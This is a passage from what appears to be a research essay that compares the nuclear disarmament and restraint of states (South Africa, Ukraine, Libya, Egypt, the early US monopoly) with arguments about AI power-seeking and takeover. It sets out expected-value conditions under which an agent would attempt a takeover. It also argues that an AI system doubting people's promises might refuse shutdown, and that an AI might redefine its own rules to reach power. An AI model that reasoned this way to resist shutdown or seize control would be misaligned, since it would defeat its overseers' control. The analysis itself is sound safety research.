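Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests a rival explanation. Egypt was weaker than Israel and had no protector it could fully rely on, so it would have had to expect an attack on any serious weapons programme. The Israeli air force had destroyed most of Egypt's on the ground in 1967 and could have reached a reactor. The two explanations lead one to expect different things:

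| Evidence | If economic opening explains restraint | If weakness and fear of attack explain it |
|---|---|---|
| When the effort ended | After rulers turned to foreign investors, from 1974 | After the defeat of 1967 |
| What would revive it | A government that turned away from the world economy | Stronger defences, or an ally that deterred an Israeli strike |
| What leaders discussed in private | Loans, trade and opponents at home | A strike before the bomb was ready |

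The timing supports weakness as the explanation for Egypt's restraint, or at least counts against *infitah* as the original cause. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Nuclear Weapons Program* says Egypt dropped its nuclear ambitions after the 1967 defeat, and NTI puts the end in 1973. Both dates come before the economic opening. Nasser also ran a state-led, inward-looking economy, so by Solingen's theory he should have wanted a bomb more than Sadat did. Yet he never started a crash programme, even in the early 1960s, when Egypt could have afforded one.

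Solingen's account does better at explaining why Egypt didn't try again. Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, thirteen years after signing it, and Gregory reports that one reason was to get foreign technology for nuclear power stations. The proposal for a nuclear-free zone is weaker evidence for this account, because a state that could not match Israel's weapons would also have wanted a treaty that removed them.

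Later events don't show which of the two explanations is right either. Peace with Israel in 1979 made an attack less likely but also made a bomb less necessary. The Muslim Brotherhood, a religious movement that might be less cooperative according to Solingen's theory, won the presidency in 2012, but the army removed it after a year. The best evidence would be records of what Nasser and Sadat told their advisers. If they often discussed an Israeli strike on a reactor, that would support the explanation from weakness. Gregory puts more weight on money and the lack of sustained political support.

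That last reason fits Walsh's finding that government organisation mattered more than threats, and it supports neither side of the argument about instrumental convergence. If a government wants a bomb but fails to organise the work, its failure is no evidence about its values and only weak evidence about what others would have let it do.

### Goals that have a history

The formal power-seeking results treat all permutations of an agent's goals alike, but a government's goals come from its history, including wars, elections, party quarrels and sometimes a leader's youth in a rebel army. An AI system's goals, as far as it has any, come from its training.

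The process that forms agents' goals can make the symmetric count irrelevant. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two doors, nine in ten of the agents it produces like outcome A best. Only one in ten will then choose the door that leads to B and C, although two thirds of the possible assignments still favour it. A different process could produce agents that nearly all choose that door.

If values caused some nuclear restraint, they kept some states from pursuing a weapon that would have been useful to them. India is a small example of Thorstad's point that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. According to Sagan, Indian officials rejected the protection of a single superpower's guarantee because it would have compromised the country's non-alignment, which they also valued.

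Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar criticism of general arguments that AI will seek power in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). One such argument holds that training on many different tasks will teach a system that power helps with nearly all of them, so that it comes to seek power as a habit. Amodei regards this as a loose argument about incentives that some people mistake for a proof, and he thinks it assumes that a system pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. In his account, models absorb many humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to go about its work, so the model need not work out its methods from the goal alone. Amodei still takes the danger seriously, and thinks a model could come to seek power in less tidy ways, such as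 by imitating stories in which machines rebel.

The usual reply is that systems capable enough to matter will seek power anyway. Power is still useful to an agent with many goals, since it can serve most of them at once. Developers also want systems that can finish long and difficult projects, and a system that gathers resources and overcomes obstacles will finish more of them. Training and competition could therefore favour power-seeking even if nobody intended it. A scruple may also hold only while there is little to gain by breaking it. If an agent's dislike of taking power has a weight of 2, it will turn down power worth 1 but accept power worth 10, and a more capable agent will have more chances to make large gains.

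Nuclear history gives this reply some support. India and France had many goals besides security, and both built the bomb. Iran set aside its religious objection when the war put more at risk. Canada and Japan are evidence against the reply, because they became far more able to build a bomb after the 1950s but no more likely to do so. However, both had American protection, so their values were never their only reason to refrain. A clearer counterexample would be a threatened, unprotected state that expected a bomb to make it safer but refused it on principle. None of the cases here clearly fits that description.

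Even such a state would not show that training can reliably instil the same values in an AI system. Canada's dislike of nuclear weapons developed without anyone designing it, among people who already shared a horror of mass killing and could argue with their government and vote it out. An AI developer has to produce restraint deliberately, and then distinguish a system that doesn't want power from one that is waiting for a better opportunity. Researchers have the same difficulty with states, and still disagree about Egypt after decades of archival work and interviews with the officials involved.

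## States that gave up weapons or programmes they already had

Unlike Egypt, a state that has a bomb has already paid for it and no longer has to fear an attack before the first one is ready. If it disarms anyway, that looks like better evidence against the pursuit claim than any case of a state that never built one. Four states have given up nuclear weapons on their territory. South Africa had built its own, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. Libya often appears on the same list, but it gave up a programme that had not yet produced a bomb.

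### South Africa's six bombs

De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, told parliament that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and since destroyed them. By his account, the government decided to build them in 1974 because it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. Cuban troops began building up in Angola the next year, and South Africa was so isolated that it could not count on outside help. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, date the formal decision to 1978.

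Former leaders agree that they never meant to use the bombs in a war. They planned to keep the bombs secret until an invasion threatened, and then to tell the United States privately. If that had no effect, they would announce the bombs and perhaps test one. They hoped this would persuade the Americans to intervene, so the bombs were mainly a way to influence a stronger country that had no duty to help.

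South Africa's nuclear programme was cheap. PPNN's *South Africa's nuclear deterrent programme and non-proliferation policy* (1993), a paper from a workshop in Zimbabwe, puts the total cost at 700 to 800 million rand, less than half a per cent of the defence budget. About 400 people worked on the programme at any one time. Saving money was probably not the main reason for ending it.

South Africa's position changed in December 1988, when it signed an agreement with Angola and Cuba. Namibia, which South Africa had ruled, would become independent, and 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided within about two months to scrap the bombs. Workers had taken them apart by early July 1991, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July. De Klerk told parliament that the deterrent had become superfluous and was hindering better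 foreign relations.

### Why de Klerk scrapped them

De Klerk's explanation fits the security model, but it is not the only one. *White Elephants* (Babbage, 2004) contrasts it with an idealist explanation, in which South Africa disarmed as a signal to Western democracies. De Klerk's own recollections give this some support. He says his foreign minister, Pik Botha, told him that two steps would improve relations with the world: releasing Nelson Mandela, and dismantling the bombs and joining the treaty.

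Another explanation is that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's party. Niel Barnard, who ran the intelligence service, said this was an important reason, and that he worried about Mandela's friendship with Muammar Qaddafi of Libya. But Waldo Stumpf, who helped run the dismantling, never got the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would act irresponsibly. Stumpf thought de Klerk wanted one less complication in a difficult transfer of power.

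*Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid* (MacKinnon, 2025) reports that Möser looked for evidence of this fear of an ANC bomb in archives and interviews for a 2024 book and found none. That finding is weakened because the government destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about the programme, according to South African History Online. Some people later explained the destruction as a way to stop a future government from rebuilding the bombs. However, the highly enriched uranium from the bombs stayed in the country, and a government mainly worried about an ANC bomb would hardly have left behind the part that is hardest to make. MacKinnon notes that ANC governments have kept large stores of such uranium despite American efforts to get them to give it up.

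The timing does not distinguish between these explanations, because the Cuban withdrawal, the fall of the Berlin Wall, the decision to disarm and Mandela's release all came within about fourteen months.

A secret foreign ministry memorandum from September 1988, which van Wyk and Möser found in the diplomatic archives, is more helpful because its unknown author wrote it three months before the Angola agreement. The author asks whom South Africa could use such a weapon against in a sparsely populated region. Suspicions that the country had a bomb had not stopped ANC attacks or foreign sanctions, and if South Africa confirmed them, the superpowers might attack first. Some officials therefore already doubted that the bombs were useful when Cuban troops were still in Angola. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews and found some support for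 each of the main explanations, but judged that the threat had always been remote and that nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it.

De Klerk has also said that he had had moral misgivings about the bombs since he first learned of them as a minister, and that destroying a neighbour's city was unthinkable. He may well have felt this, but he acted on it only as president, and he admitted that the end of the regional wars had left possible opponents of his decision without arguments. It is hard to know whether he would, or could, have scrapped the bombs in 1985.

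South Africa gave up a working arsenal, but on any of these accounts premise 3 of the argument from restraint was doubtful by then, because the bombs no longer protected the country from much and getting rid of them brought trade, technology and acceptance.

### The Soviet weapons in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had between them. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Ukraine, counts 176 long-range missiles and 44 bombers there. About 2,500 smaller, tactical warheads were also in Ukraine, and all of them had gone to Russia by May 1992.

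Belarus had 81 missiles with one warhead each. Kazakhstan had 40 bombers and 104 much larger missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each. Both agreed fairly quickly to give them up. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, wavered in early 1992, when Russian officials thought he might try to keep some, but by May he had returned to his original preference for having none.

Ukraine could not fire the missiles on its soil without Russia. Both governments said at the time that a launch needed orders from both the Russian rocket forces' headquarters and the Ukrainian president. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Moscow alone had the authority to launch. The accounts differ over whether Ukraine had a veto, but a veto over Russia's use of the missiles would not have helped Ukraine deter Russia.

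Soon after independence, officers of the rocket army in Ukraine met officials for a day to discuss what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukraine would need its own system for controlling and launching the missiles. The warheads would last only 10 to 15 years, and many would expire before 2000. Some needed fresh tritium, a radioactive gas that increases the force of an explosion and decays over time. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be sure that old or new warheads would work. The force would certainly cost billions of dollars, and perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was shrinking.

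The officials also doubted that nuclear weapons would help with the kinds of political pressure they expected from Russia. They accepted that Ukraine should disarm, but the government never disclosed the review. Pifer suspects that disclosing it would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position. This makes it hard to infer a state's motives from its behaviour, because a government that has decided its weapons aren't worth keeping will still act as though it values them, so that others offer more in return.

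### The bargain and the Budapest Memorandum

Other governments wanted the weapons gone. Some American officials had thought that a Ukrainian arsenal might restrain Russia, but Secretary of State James Baker insisted on a single nuclear power in the former Soviet Union and hinted that American aid depended on it. Ukraine's parliament held out for better terms. In April 1993, 162 Ukrainian politicians signed a list of 13 preconditions, according to UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*. They wanted security assurances, money for dismantling the weapons and payment for the uranium in the warheads.

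In January 1994, Russia agreed to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel in return for the uranium in its warheads, and the United States agreed to help pay for destroying its missiles, silos and bombers. The last warheads had gone to Russia by June 1996. By the end of the decade, Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American aid.

The security assurances came in the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, which Presidents Kuchma, Yeltsin and Clinton and the British prime minister, John Major, signed on 5 December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States made six commitments, the last of them jointly with Ukraine:

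- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the United Nations Charter;
- not to use economic pressure to make it serve their interests;
- to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered, or faced a threat of, aggression involving nuclear weapons;
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear state;
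- to consult one another if a question arose about these commitments.

None of them promised to defend Ukraine. The commitment to seek help covered only aggression involving nuclear weapons, and it relied on the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Ukraine had wanted more, but the Western powers had refused guarantees to Poland and Hungary. WISE International's *NPT and East Europe* quotes one diplomat as saying that giving Ukraine a guarantee would have looked like giving in to nuclear blackmail.

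Russia broke the first two commitments in 2014, when it annexed Crimea and fuelled a war in eastern Ukraine, and again in 2022 with a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but did not fight, and the memorandum did not oblige them to.

### Whether Ukraine could have kept a deterrent

In 1993, John Mearsheimer warned against Ukraine's nuclear disarmament in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and that no country, including the United States, would give it a meaningful security guarantee. He concluded that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter a Russian attack, so the West should help Ukraine keep them safely instead of pressing it to give them up.

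Many Ukrainians now see their country's nuclear disarmament as a mistake. Sinovets and Budjeryn, two specialists on the subject, observe that this view became more common after 2014. The Kyiv Independent, drawing on the memories of former minister Yuriy Kostenko, calls disarmament a fatal mistake by leaders who still thought of Russia as a big brother.

The counterargument is that Ukraine had no usable deterrent to keep. Mariana Budjeryn explains in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today) that Russia was the only Soviet successor that could design and produce warheads. Responsible Statecraft (2023) cites her research to argue that keeping the weapons would have isolated Ukraine and that Ukraine could not have afforded a programme to maintain them. But Ukraine had some of what it needed, since most of the strategic warheads were on missiles built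 in Ukraine, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

One estimate from the 1990s was that Ukraine would need five to seven years to restore a nuclear capability. If that was right, Ukraine could have had a deterrent around 2000, well before Russia took Crimea. Until then, it would have had a collapsing economy, no Western aid, and a nuclear-armed neighbour that regarded the warheads as its own and would have had a strong reason to attack before the deterrent was ready. Mearsheimer was right that Russia was a danger and that Ukraine lacked a security guarantee, but neither point shows that Ukraine could have built a deterrent.

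Ukrainian leaders also had less reason to fear Russia in 1994 than the later wars suggest. Farago cites research from the period which found that most Ukrainians did not see Russia as an enemy to deter with nuclear weapons. Nationalists in parliament did, and the government worried that Russia had not fully accepted Ukraine's independence, but few expected an invasion. Giving up the weapons could therefore have been a reasonable decision at the time, even though it turned out terribly.

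### Libya

Libya had much less to give up. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Qaddafi announced that Libya would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought bomb designs and parts for thousands of uranium-enriching centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But it had completed only a test line of nine centrifuges and had enriched no uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, judged that Libya was still years from a weapon.

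Qaddafi had long been trying to bargain away the programme. Monteiro and Debs describe a Libyan review in 1990–91 which concluded that the United States was more likely to attack without the Soviet Union to hold it back. Libya then offered several times to end the programme in return for normal relations with the West. When the offers failed, it put more effort into the bomb in the mid-1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, when an American intervention seemed even more likely, it tried again and reached a deal.

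Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 is poor evidence that it was indifferent to power, because an agent that wanted security and saw the bomb as one way to get it would behave the same way.

The deal ended most American sanctions, but it didn't save Qaddafi. When he tried to crush an uprising in 2011, NATO aircraft attacked his forces, and rebels killed him that October. The Western powers had not promised in 2003 to let him put down a revolt by any means. Nobody knows whether Libya could have built a bomb by 2011 if it had kept its programme, or whether the United States would have attacked Libya before it could.

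Leaders elsewhere paid more attention to the outcome than to these details. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before invading it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Qaddafi's surrender of his equipment with Iran's refusal to back down. In 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, suggested Libya as a model for North Korea. Kim Kye-gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, replied that it was absurd to compare North Korea, a nuclear weapon state, with Libya, which had barely started nuclear development. Kim had an interest in drawing this distinction, but it was accurate.

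### A working arsenal and a grave threat

| State | What it gave up | Threat at the time | Payment or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six working bombs | Much reduced | Isolation, and the prospect of ending it |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads it could not launch by itself | Uncertain, and grave later | Both |
| Belarus and Kazakhstan | Soviet warheads | Fewer disputes with Russia than Ukraine had | Both |
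| Libya | Centrifuge parts and bomb designs | Grave | Both |

No state has given up a working arsenal under its own control while it still faced a grave threat. South Africa did not face such a threat when it gave up its arsenal, and Libya was threatened but had no arsenal to give up. Ukraine comes closest to being an exception, but it did not control the weapons, and its leaders did not foresee how bad the threat would become.

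This supports a version of the pursuit claim in which threatened agents hold on to power they can use. The support is limited, because only ten states have ever built the bomb and only one of them gave it up. Of the other nine, Britain and France kept their arsenals even after the Soviet Union collapsed and the danger that had justified them became much smaller. So the end of a threat does not reliably lead to disarmament, perhaps because threats can return and keeping a bomb is easier than building one again.

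### The commitment problem

A threatened state may refuse to disarm even when a bargain exists that would leave both sides better off, because promises to a disarmed party are easy to break. If disarming weakens the state, attacking it becomes more attractive, and the other side may no longer want to keep a promise it made sincerely. The political scientist James Fearon made this commitment problem well known in 1995 as one reason rational states fight wars that both would prefer to avoid.

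Suppose two states divide a territory worth 100. The weaker one has a bomb, which lets it hold a share worth 60, and its rival holds the other 40. The arsenal and the hostility it causes reduce what each state gets by 10, leaving them with 50 and 30. If the weaker state gave up the bomb and the border stayed where it was, they would have 60 and 40, and both would gain.

Without the bomb, however, the weaker state could defend only 20, so its rival could break its promise and seize another 40. Suppose the resulting sanctions and lost trust would reduce the rival's total by 15. The rival would still end up with 65, more than the 40 it would have by keeping its promise. The weaker state can foresee this and prefers 50 with a bomb to 20 without one, so it keeps the bomb, and both states miss the better outcome.

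If the weaker state is unsure what its rival will do, it should disarm only if it puts the chance of betrayal below one in four. At one in ten, disarming is worth 56 on average, compared with 50 for not disarming. Ukraine's leaders may have seen Russia roughly this way in 1994. At one in two, disarming is worth only 40, so the state will want a payment of more than 10 in advance.

Each broken promise to a state that disarmed can lead the next state to demand more in return for disarming. Romeo Squared (2018) reports that Sinovets and Budjeryn drew this conclusion from Russia's conduct in Crimea and eastern Ukraine, and expected states in future disarmament deals to demand much more than Ukraine received.

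There are ways around the problem. In the example, the rival's promise becomes believable if the rival would lose more than 40 by breaking it. A third country could ensure this by promising to fight. Compensation that nobody can take back also helps. Ukraine kept the reactor fuel and American money it received, but its borders depended on a promise. South Africa didn't face the problem, because by 1989 it no longer had an enemy likely to exploit its weakness.

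An agent can have this reason to keep power even if it does not want power for its own sake and would rather never have acquired any. The weaker state in the example wants only to keep its 60. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that people ask to accept shutdown or hand back control, if it doubts their promises and has goals that they might later set back. It would not apply to a system whose goals did not conflict with theirs, or to one that cared more about leaving the decision to people than about what they decided.

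## How far states resemble AI agents

Some states went without the bomb because they tried to build one and failed. Their failure is not evidence of restraint, but it raises a doubt about premise 2 of the argument from restraint, which holds that states are capable goal-directed agents. A government can want a bomb and have the money for one but still be unable to get its officials and scientists to produce it.

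### States that could not organise a bomb

Jacques Hymans, who had earlier attributed leaders' nuclear ambitions to fear and pride, later examined why so many of those ambitions failed. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* counts 17 "dedicated" weapons projects, meaning that top leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote in 2013, and those three took about 17 years. The later projects did worse even though most of the science was public by then and smugglers sold much of the equipment.

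Hymans doubts that money explains the difference. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and got nothing usable, and the countries that failed were on average richer per head than those that succeeded. He doesn't attribute the difference mainly to inspections either, since they were weak until the early 1990s. Neither the International Atomic Energy Agency nor Western intelligence knew about Iraq's huge secret project until after the 1991 war.

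In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans explains the difference by how projects are managed. He argues that scientists and engineers do well when they control their own work and badly when a ruler can overrule them on technical questions, and that the rulers who most want a bomb interfere the most. He draws on the histories of Iraq, Yugoslavia, Argentina and China. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of the book, recounts how Saddam Hussein's cousin Hussein Kamel took over Iraq's project in 1987. Kamel abruptly switched to a different method of enriching uranium, bought parts on the black market and set impossible deadlines. By the end of the 1991 war, Iraq had not accumulated any enriched uranium from the new centrifuges.

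China was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, but it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits the project's manager, Nie Rongzhen, who left decisions to the experts. If Nie had been only a competent manager, the project would probably not have produced a bomb before the Cultural Revolution of 1966.

Like its rivals, Hymans's theory can be stretched somewhat to fit awkward cases. It predicts that China should have failed, so he has to attribute China's success to one exceptional man. American pressure on new programmes also grew in the 1970s, so bad management may not explain the whole decline. Still, the histories change how some countries should be classified. Yugoslavia and Sweden seemed to be the only two threatened states that had no protector and chose on their own to go without the bomb. But in Hymans's account, Tito ordered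 his generals to match India after its 1974 test and they failed, which leaves Sweden as the only example.

The interpretation of Iraq also depends on the account. Debs and Monteiro treat it as a weak state that others stopped by force, whereas Hymans thinks the project had largely failed on its own by 1990 and that Saddam had given up on his scientists before the war began. On either account Iraq was seeking power, so the case doesn't help critics of the pursuit claim. But if Hymans is right, Iraq is weaker evidence that outsiders can reliably stop a competent agent.

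### Whether AI agents are more coherent

An AI system that wanted power would also have to stick to a plan for getting it. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls this requirement adequate execution coherence, meaning that the system's current plan must not fail because the system later pursues something else. Recent research has measured several other properties under the name of coherence, and the results don't all support the same conclusion.

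One point of comparison is whether a system's preferences are consistent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and had them start work on whichever they chose. The researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also finds substantial but imperfect consistency, and that the models struggled to describe the goals that best explained their own decisions.

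Consistent preferences may have little effect on behaviour, though. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest with about 94 per cent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, translations and other texts for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other models compared pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Entries written for an outcome the writer ranked highly beat entries for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. Entries written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time.

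The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. But entries written for harmful causes did worse than entries with no cause attached, so a promised consequence could affect the quality of the work. On this evidence, a model can rank outcomes as neatly as a government does in a white paper without working harder for the ones it ranks highest.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They split a system's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it is variance because the average answer is right. They measure a system's incoherence as the share of its error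 that comes from variance. If a system competently pursued the wrong goal, its error would be mostly bias.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This also held between long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest. The same paper also reports a survey in which one group of people rated the intelligence of organisations, animals and AI models, and another group rated their coherence. Those rated more intelligent were rated less coherent.

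*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense, since a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In the discussion that followed, one of the paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The paper's models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are also from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. A commenter argues that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more, and the same point applies to states.

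So neither states nor AI agents are clearly more coherent. A state may pursue conflicting goals because its people have goals of their own, as India's quarrelling officials did. Copies of one AI model don't have competing careers, but they may act differently on the same instructions. Companies are also trying to build AI systems that can complete long projects. If a system doesn't seek power today only because it can't carry out a long plan, the reason is incapacity, as it was for Iraq, and that may not last.

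### What the choice depends on

Carlsmith's 2025 essay also revises the treatment of incentives in the 2021 report, which Carlsmith now thinks left instrumental convergence too vague. The essay compares an agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, because an agent with some motivation to seek power may still prefer the alternative. The comparison depends on how much the agent wants what it would get, how likely the plan is to succeed, how much the agent minds failing, what it would have to do along the way, and how good the alternative is.

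Suppose success is worth 100 to an agent and failure −50. The agent also dislikes the lying and stealing that the attempt requires, which takes off another 10 whether it succeeds or not. Its best alternative is worth 60. If p is the chance of success, it should try only if:

100p − 50(1 − p) − 10 > 60

So p must be above 0.8. A state considering the bomb faces the same kind of comparison. Success brings a working arsenal, failure brings an air strike, and the alternative may be an ally's protection.

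The result depends heavily on the value of the alternative. One guess, made in a reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's argument, is that AI systems would value their best harmless option at close to zero because their values would barely overlap with ours. In the example, if the alternative is worth 0, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.4.

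Carlsmith argues that most of these questions don't arise in the classic case for AI danger, because it assumes that takeover is easy. Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. An agent with such an advantage hardly has to consider failure. If it also has many routes to power, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its scruples. At a 99 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 88.5 in the example (98.5 before subtracting the 10 for lying and stealing), so even an agent with an alternative worth 80 should make it. A very slight wish for power is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom's illustration is a machine that has made the one paperclip it was asked for, and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it did. If the attempt had even a small chance of destroying the paperclip, the machine would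 do better not to try.

Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is most predictive when an agent has nearly absolute power within reach. The states that gave up their nuclear programmes were far from that position, so their restraint tells us little about an agent with a decisive advantage.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that any AI system will have a decisive advantage. Other AI systems, perhaps only slightly weaker, would already exist and could help guard against the strongest. People would then depend on these guards, which might join an attempt to take power or make their own. People can also limit what a system is able to do and shape what it wants. Nuclear policy has done both, using the threat of attack to limit what states can do and the treaty norm to shape what they want. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely only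 on shaping motives when systems are smarter than people and want strange things.

### The American monopoly

The United States came closest to such an advantage between 1945 and August 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have tried to stop the Soviet Union from ever getting one, and some Americans wanted it to. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly urged a largely nuclear preventive war in a secret 1948 memo. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could seriously damage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for the president's attention. Outside the government, Dialogue Review names the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the supporters.

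The two American officials who called for preventive war most publicly did so in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear weapon. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended it in an interview and lost his post. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

It is doubtful that the US nuclear monopoly was a decisive advantage. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 bombs in 1945, 32 in 1947 and 235 in 1949, and other counts are lower, with 13 in mid-1947. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, one plan called for dropping 196 bombs on 20 Soviet urban centres when the United States had nine. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and expected to lose up to 35 per cent of the bombers.

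Even a well-supplied attack might not have won the war. A 1949 study described by Gentile concluded that atomic strikes on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. These risks were a reason to wait, and the political scientist George Quester, quoted in the forum thread *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, noted that those who most feared Soviet intentions would have been more hesitant to threaten war before the arsenal had grown. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States probably could have prevented a Soviet bomb and chose not to press its advantage. That may be true of 1949, when there were many more bombs than in 1946, but prevention would still have meant a major war in Europe.

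Moral scruples also mattered. Gentile attributes the rejection of preventive war partly to uncertainty about what would justify it and partly to the ideal that America does not attack first. President Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence into the earlier period, so the memoirs are better evidence of his later views than of his views at the time.

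The officers who favoured a first strike tried to get around the moral objection to it by redefining an act of war. Anderson argued, in a report he had largely written, that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy America, so striking first would be defence. Carlsmith worries that AI systems might do something similar, by finding a route to power that falls just outside their own definition of what they must not do. The United States respected the moral objection in the 1940s, but it would also have lost a great deal in a war. It did start a preventive war in 2003, against Iraq, when it expected to lose little. These were different governments half a century apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

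The nuclear monopoly counts against the idea that any agent with a lead will use it to take everything. It doesn't show what an agent would do if it could win almost certainly and at little loss to itself. Today's nuclear powers may not provide such a case either. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Rodriguez, argue that even if AI made a first strike 95 per cent effective, launching one would be a massive gamble. A strike that effective against 200 warheads would still leave ten, and the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real target.

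### Lawful ways to get what one wants

States that went without nuclear weapons usually had other ways to pursue their goals. Japan grew rich by trade under American protection, and treaties gave even weak states some standing to complain. An AI system with strange goals might also do best by lawful means. If it wanted paperclips, it could sell its work and buy a great many. To seize power, it would have to fight people and other AI systems whose plans it threatened, and it could lose everything. If different values were enough to make conquest worthwhile, people would try to conquer one another far more often than they do.

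This is a good argument as long as the system needs others or has reason to fear them. Suppose trading with humans is worth 30 to it, while seizing what they have would gain it 50 but lose it 40 in fighting. Trade is then better, by 30 to 10. If the system later becomes strong enough to lose only 5 in fighting, and self-sufficient enough that trade is worth only 10, seizure is better by 45 to 10. Neanderthals could in principle have traded with modern humans, but they died out. No state has ever become that independent of the rest of the world, so there is no example of what a state would do in that position.

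AI systems also can't currently own property or enforce contracts. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) proposes changing that. It argues that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. If AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small exchanges, and either side would lose future exchanges if it attacked.

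In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory of war between states to conflict between humans and AI. War becomes more likely when the sides can't judge each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. Both problems could be worse with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and may grow suddenly. A disarming state worries that its rival will break a promise in ten years, but people who made a bargain with an AI system might have to worry that next year's version will break it.

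Trade also requires each side to have something the other will work for. Wang and colleagues, who include Goldstein and Salib, suggest that AI preferences could provide a basis for such trade. But Zhou and Ackerman found that the models they tested did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly, so promising a present-day model something it would enjoy may not give it much reason to keep a bargain. Peaceful trade could also leave people with very little power if AI systems gradually earned most of the wealth.

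### Number, speed and visibility

There are fewer than 200 states, and their nuclear decisions are not independent, because the same two superpowers pressed many of them to abstain. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, states started 24 nuclear weapons programmes in more than sixty years. AI systems may soon make more decisions in a day than governments have made about nuclear weapons since 1945. If a system tried to gain power improperly in only one task in 10,000, it would still make about a hundred attempts in a million tasks.

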